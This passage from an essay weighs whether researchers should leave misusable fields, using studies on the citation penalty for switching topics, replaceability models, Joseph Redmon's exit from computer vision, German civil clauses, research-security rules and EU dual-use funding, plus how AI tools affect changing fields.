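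Hill and colleagues called a paper high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. They call this gap the pivot penalty, and it has grown over the past five decades.

The gap is much smaller between papers by the same researcher. People who make large pivots therefore differ from those who don't, perhaps because researchers who are doing well have less reason to move. For a student considering a move, the smaller gap is a better guide to how it would affect their own work.

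The COVID-19 pandemic provided another test, because researchers from many fields suddenly turned to the same topic. COVID-19 papers drew many citations, but those whose authors had moved furthest from their earlier work did worse than those whose authors came from nearby fields. So the penalty for pivoting isn't just a result of researchers choosing unpopular topics.

*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) summarises an evaluator's concerns about an earlier version of the paper. The evaluator thought that the paper under-explored the benefits of pivoting, that the rewards might arrive at a different time, and that journals' preferences might have changed. The evaluator also questioned measuring pivots by journal instead of by field. A mathematician could move between two distant subjects while citing the same general journals, and the formula would record hardly any change.

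Lower citation counts also don't necessarily mean worse research. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that American scientists with Chinese co-authors received fewer citations after government investigations began, but could not establish whether their papers had become worse or other people had become less willing to cite them. Researchers who move to a new field may likewise be cited less because few people there know them, even if their work is just as good.

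### Moving early or late

Hill and colleagues found the penalty at every career stage, not only among older scientists with established reputations. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found it as early as doctoral admissions, where applicants who wanted to change disciplines were less likely to get in. Those who did enrol were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptionally successful research.

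A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty. This evidence is only suggestive, because applicants who can get such a letter may also be better prepared. Still, a vision student who wants to move to programming languages could spend a summer working with a researcher in that field before applying, which would be useful preparation even if the letter made no difference.

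Other studies suggest that moving becomes easier with experience. In biomedicine, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* associates a one-standard-deviation increase in specialisation with about 25% more citations per paper. This reward shrinks over a career but doesn't become a penalty. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists switched topics less than others in their first 12 years and more than others after that. But early switching may be a result of low productivity, since people often abandon a topic when they are getting nowhere with it.

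Staying on the same topic can be the worse choice when a field is changing quickly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied machine learning after 2013, when deep learning was replacing older methods. Researchers who stuck to their earlier topics published more papers, but their work had less impact. But most of those who adapted stayed in machine learning, so this is better evidence for learning a new method than for leaving the field.

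### What it takes to change a scientist's topic

A government or charity could pay many scientists to move to safer work. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated the cost of getting scientists to switch topics, using applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sometimes sets aside money for topics it thinks scientists are neglecting.

Scientists responded to the money, but much more to how closely the topic matched their past work. Being in the top 1% for similarity raised a scientist's chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

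Moving a scientist's next project by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in expected funding. Myers's working paper put this at an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). One standard deviation is a small move. In Myers's example, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, and one standard deviation is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and next testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Moving from computer vision to type theory is a much larger change.

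Moving is expensive partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. Programmers don't need such equipment, so moving may cost less in computing. Myers also found that the scientists who applied for the targeted grants may have been productive enough to more than make up for the extra cost. And a student who fears misuse already wants to move, unlike the people the NIH had to persuade.

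These results support small moves. A gene therapist who switches from viral to non-viral delivery keeps most of their skills and equipment, and so does a computer vision researcher who switches from recognising faces to mapping forests. Funders could probably get many more scientists to make moves like these than to change disciplines.

### Replaceability

If a researcher's work would cause h units of harm, and others would do a share r of that work anyway, leaving the field prevents (1 − r)h units. With h = 10 and r = 0.9, leaving prevents 1 unit.

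Researchers are easy to replace when the next steps are obvious, many people have the skills, and money limits the number of posts more than talent does. A popular vision group that loses a doctoral student can admit the next applicant. Researchers are hard to replace when very few people can do the work, or when they all stop together, as the scientists who had hoped to build mirror bacteria did.

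Even leading scientists are partly replaceable. Myers cites a 2019 study by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues of fields in which a prominent scientist had died early. The scientist's collaborators published less in the field afterwards, but researchers from neighbouring fields moved in and kept it going. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, so they weren't simply finishing what the dead scientist had started. A researcher's departure may therefore change the kind of work a field produces even when the amount stays the same.

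Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, explain why researchers who leave popular areas are so easily replaced. In their model, researchers keep joining an area until their expected reward is no better there than elsewhere. If one leaves, the expected reward for those who remain rises, which attracts someone new.

They also show why crowded areas gain little from an extra person. In the simplest version, two researchers choose between two problems. Say that one researcher working alone has a 50% chance of solving either problem, and that two working independently on the same problem have a 75% chance. Solving the first is worth 10 and solving the second is worth 6:

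| Choice | Expected value to society | Expected reward for each researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Both work on the first problem | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| One works on each problem | 8 | 5 and 3 |

Society does better if the two researchers split up, but neither wants to take the neglected problem, because staying on the crowded one is worth 3.75 to each of them and moving is worth only 3. If one moves, the chance of solving the crowded problem falls by 25 percentage points, while the chance of solving the neglected one rises by 50. So if the crowded problem were a surveillance tool and the neglected one a defence against it, the move would help the defence more than it hindered the tool. The difference would grow if someone else then took the researcher's place on the tool.

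Neglected fields can be hard to enter. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* estimated that only about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI in 2022. The field has grown since. 80,000 Hours calls it highly neglected but also warns that jobs are hard to get, partly because there are too few managers. When a field has more applicants than places, someone who takes a place adds only the difference between their work and that of the person who would otherwise have had it.

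Putting these pieces together, the harm that a move prevents is roughly

(1 − r)h + kb − d

Let b be the harm that an experienced researcher in the new field would prevent, k the share of b that a newcomer prevents, and d the harm that the newcomer's unsuccessful rival for the post would have prevented. In this example, h is still 10, r is still 0.9, and b is 5. In the worst case from Hill and colleagues, k is about 2.2/7.4, or 0.3. If the newcomer displaces nobody, d is 0 and the move prevents 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 units of harm. If k is 0.8 instead, it prevents 1 + 4 = 5 units.

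If the newcomer takes the post from an experienced specialist who can't find another, d is 5. The move then has no net benefit at k = 0.8 and a net loss of 2.5 units at k = 0.3. These figures are only illustrative, because citations are a rough measure of usefulness. But a newcomer clearly does more good by bringing new money, starting a new project or filling a post that would otherwise stay empty. 80,000 Hours says that exceptionally talented people have moved into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year, so k needn't stay low for long.

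### Joseph Redmon's exit

Joseph Redmon's departure from computer vision is a good test of whether others will take over a departing researcher's work, because other people continued YOLO under the same name. He published the first three versions in June 2015, December 2016 and April 2018, about 18 and 15 months apart. At that pace, version 4 would have appeared between July and October 2019. Alexey Bochkovskiy and two colleagues released version 4 in April 2020, two months after Redmon announced that he had stopped.

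By this estimate, Redmon's exit delayed the fourth version by six to nine months. The delay to object detection as a whole was probably shorter, since many other groups were building detectors. By June 2020, Import AI (2020) was covering another version, from different developers. YOLO was popular because it was well documented and open source, which also made Redmon easy to replace.

Changing fields seems to have set Redmon's career back considerably. His website lists no papers between 2018 and 2026, although he had five at major vision conferences from 2016 to 2018. The site also has a primer on Coq, a proof assistant, which fits his time in a programming-languages lab. His next listed paper is OlmoEarth, the satellite model, at the 2026 edition of the vision conference that honoured him in 2017. It's impossible to tell from one career how much of the gap came from changing fields, and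 a researcher may have good reasons to publish nothing for a while.

Redmon's argument was about what would happen if many researchers acted as he did. According to Synced, he said face recognition would not be developed if enough researchers considered its risks. When the computer scientist Roger Grosse suggested leaving predictions about social impact to specialists, Redmon called this "a really bad argument". A public exit might encourage others to leave, which would make its effect larger than six months of YOLO. But computer vision kept growing, and there is no good evidence of how many people followed him.

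### Civilian-only clauses

An institution can replace a researcher who leaves with someone who has fewer objections, but a rule that binds everyone there prevents this. Around 70 German universities and colleges have adopted a *Zivilklausel*, or civil clause, which commits them to research for peaceful or civilian purposes. The University of Bremen adopted one of the first, in 1986.

A clause is most useful against direct military contracts. If a Bremen professor turns down a missile project, the university shouldn't give it to another professor. But a company can take the contract to another university or do the work itself, so the clause makes researchers harder to replace within the university much more than in the country as a whole.

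A clause has even less effect on indirect hazard, because researchers still publish their results and arms companies can read them. Clauses also usually cover only military work, so a university could help the police recognise faces in a crowd without breaking its clause. Many clauses are general statements of principle, so people can disagree about whether a drone that inspects bridges is civilian. There is little evidence on whether research from universities with clauses ends up in weapons less often.

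Politicians can also remove this protection. In 2024 Bavaria passed a law that forbids civil clauses at its universities and promotes cooperation with the German armed forces. A student who chose a university for its clause could lose that protection before finishing their doctorate.

### Research-security rules

Research-security rules, such as disclosure requirements, visa checks and conditions on grants, are meant to keep sensitive knowledge from rival countries. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) looked for their effects in China's scientific papers after 2018. If the rules had mainly discouraged collaboration in sensitive fields, the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors should have fallen most in fields with both civilian and military uses.

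Instead, the share fell less in fields such as computer science, materials science and engineering (3 to 6 percentage points) than in fields such as psychology, nursing and dentistry (8 to 24 points). Wagner thinks researchers kept their most valuable partnerships despite the extra trouble and gave up the less valuable ones.

This doesn't show that the rules failed, because collaboration in computer science might have grown much more without them, and Wagner offers no causal estimate. Wagner's counts imply that the number of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors rose from about 140,000 in 2018 to about 230,000 in 2025. Their share fell because purely domestic papers increased faster, especially in health fields, where China was building up its own research. The paper is also a conference draft with some errors. For example, it gives the growth in China's total output as 54%, but by its own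 figures output more than doubled.

The draft also compares the words in computer science papers from before and after 2018. "Surveillance" became 45% less common in papers with a Chinese address and 17% more common worldwide. Civilian words such as "agriculture" and "education" rose much faster in the Chinese papers than elsewhere. Some researchers may have changed their descriptions without changing their research.

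Individual words fit the pattern less neatly. "Facial recognition" disappeared from the sampled Chinese papers, but "face recognition", which means the same thing, fell by 31%, almost exactly as much as it did worldwide. "Drone" became seven times as common, which is odd if authors were trying to avoid military language. Each sample contained only a few thousand papers, so counts of rare words can vary a lot by chance. Even so, a student can't assume that a field is becoming safer just because its abstracts mention farming more often.

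Government pressure makes scientists change topics. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, compared 6,926 American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign partners were elsewhere. After 2018, the scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the others and moved further from their usual topics. Gang Chen, an MIT professor, switched from semiconductors to fluid dynamics.

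Among scientists who changed topics, the two groups had similar federal funding afterwards, while those who kept their topics lost funding. But changing topics didn't help early-career scientists. In the most sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics, changing topics was associated with even larger losses. Since the scientists chose whether to change, some may have done so because their funding prospects were already poor.

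Scientists with Chinese partners were also more likely to leave research altogether. By the end of 2021, 8% had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others. These rules target foreign partnerships, not harmful topics, so the scientists who moved or left weren't necessarily doing anything dangerous. A policy to steer researchers away from work that could be misused would have to specify much more precisely what they should stop doing, and would need to pay younger scientists to retrain.

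### European money for dual-use research

A change in funding rules can make a field more military even if the same researchers stay in it. Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme for 2021–2027, funds only projects that focus exclusively on civilian applications, and a separate fund pays for defence research. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed letting the next programme, for 2028–2034, support research designed for both civilian and military use.

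Other countries are moving in the same direction. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) argues that governments increasingly see dependence on foreign AI as a weakness and that defence is driving more of their technology investment.

Armies could already use published civilian research, but the new rules could shorten the path from research to military use and make that use more frequent. A civilian group that studies how drones navigate might test them in good weather with a working satellite signal. A group with a defence partner would also test them while someone jams the signal, and might deliver software that runs on a military drone. The second group's work would be more directly hazardous even if both groups published similar equations.

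Whether this counts as a higher misuse risk depends partly on the student's view of European defence. Someone who thinks a better-armed Europe makes war less likely may welcome the change, while a pacifist won't. But either could find, several years after choosing the field, that their work serves a purpose they hadn't agreed to. By then it may be hard to switch fields, because they have a thesis to finish or staff who depend on the next grant.

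The comparison of fields therefore needs updating whenever a major funder changes its rules. A student can ask a prospective supervisor who pays for the group and whether members may opt out of a defence project. Skills that are useful in several fields, such as statistics or software verification, make it easier to leave later.

### AI that does research

AI systems could make it easier for researchers to change fields, because they can explain an unfamiliar literature, write code and carry out analyses that a newcomer hasn't learned to do. Wagner used Anthropic's Claude to help with the scripts, data analysis and figures for the research-security study. But Wagner is an established scholar of international collaboration and could judge whether the results made sense. A newcomer would get the same help but find it harder to notice a mistake.

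The same AI systems make a departing researcher easier to replace, as the two near-identical proofs about the secretary problem suggest. When AI can do much of the work, a laboratory that loses a researcher may not need to hire another. In the earlier example, raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 would reduce the harm prevented by leaving from 1 unit to 0.1.

AI probably won't replace departing researchers equally in every field. James Evans and colleagues analysed 41 million papers in a study published in January 2026. According to FQxI's *Risky Business*, they found that authors who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't, and that AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. If that continues, AI will replace people fastest in crowded fields, where leaving already achieves little, and work on neglected problems will keep more of its value.

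Ambitious and well-funded scientists may be more likely to use AI, so the threefold difference in output may not all be due to AI. The study also came out before the most capable research agents of 2026, which might be better at exploring unfamiliar subjects. Computing power is limited, so a company that assigns its agents to protein design has fewer left for other work.

No one has yet measured the two effects that matter most to the student. The first is whether AI help reduces the penalty for changing fields. Researchers could apply the method of Hill and colleagues to people who switched with AI help, but papers from 2026 will need several years to collect citations. The second is whether AI agents take over the projects of researchers who leave. Measuring this would require following laboratories that lost someone, since it is rarely clear from publication records alone.
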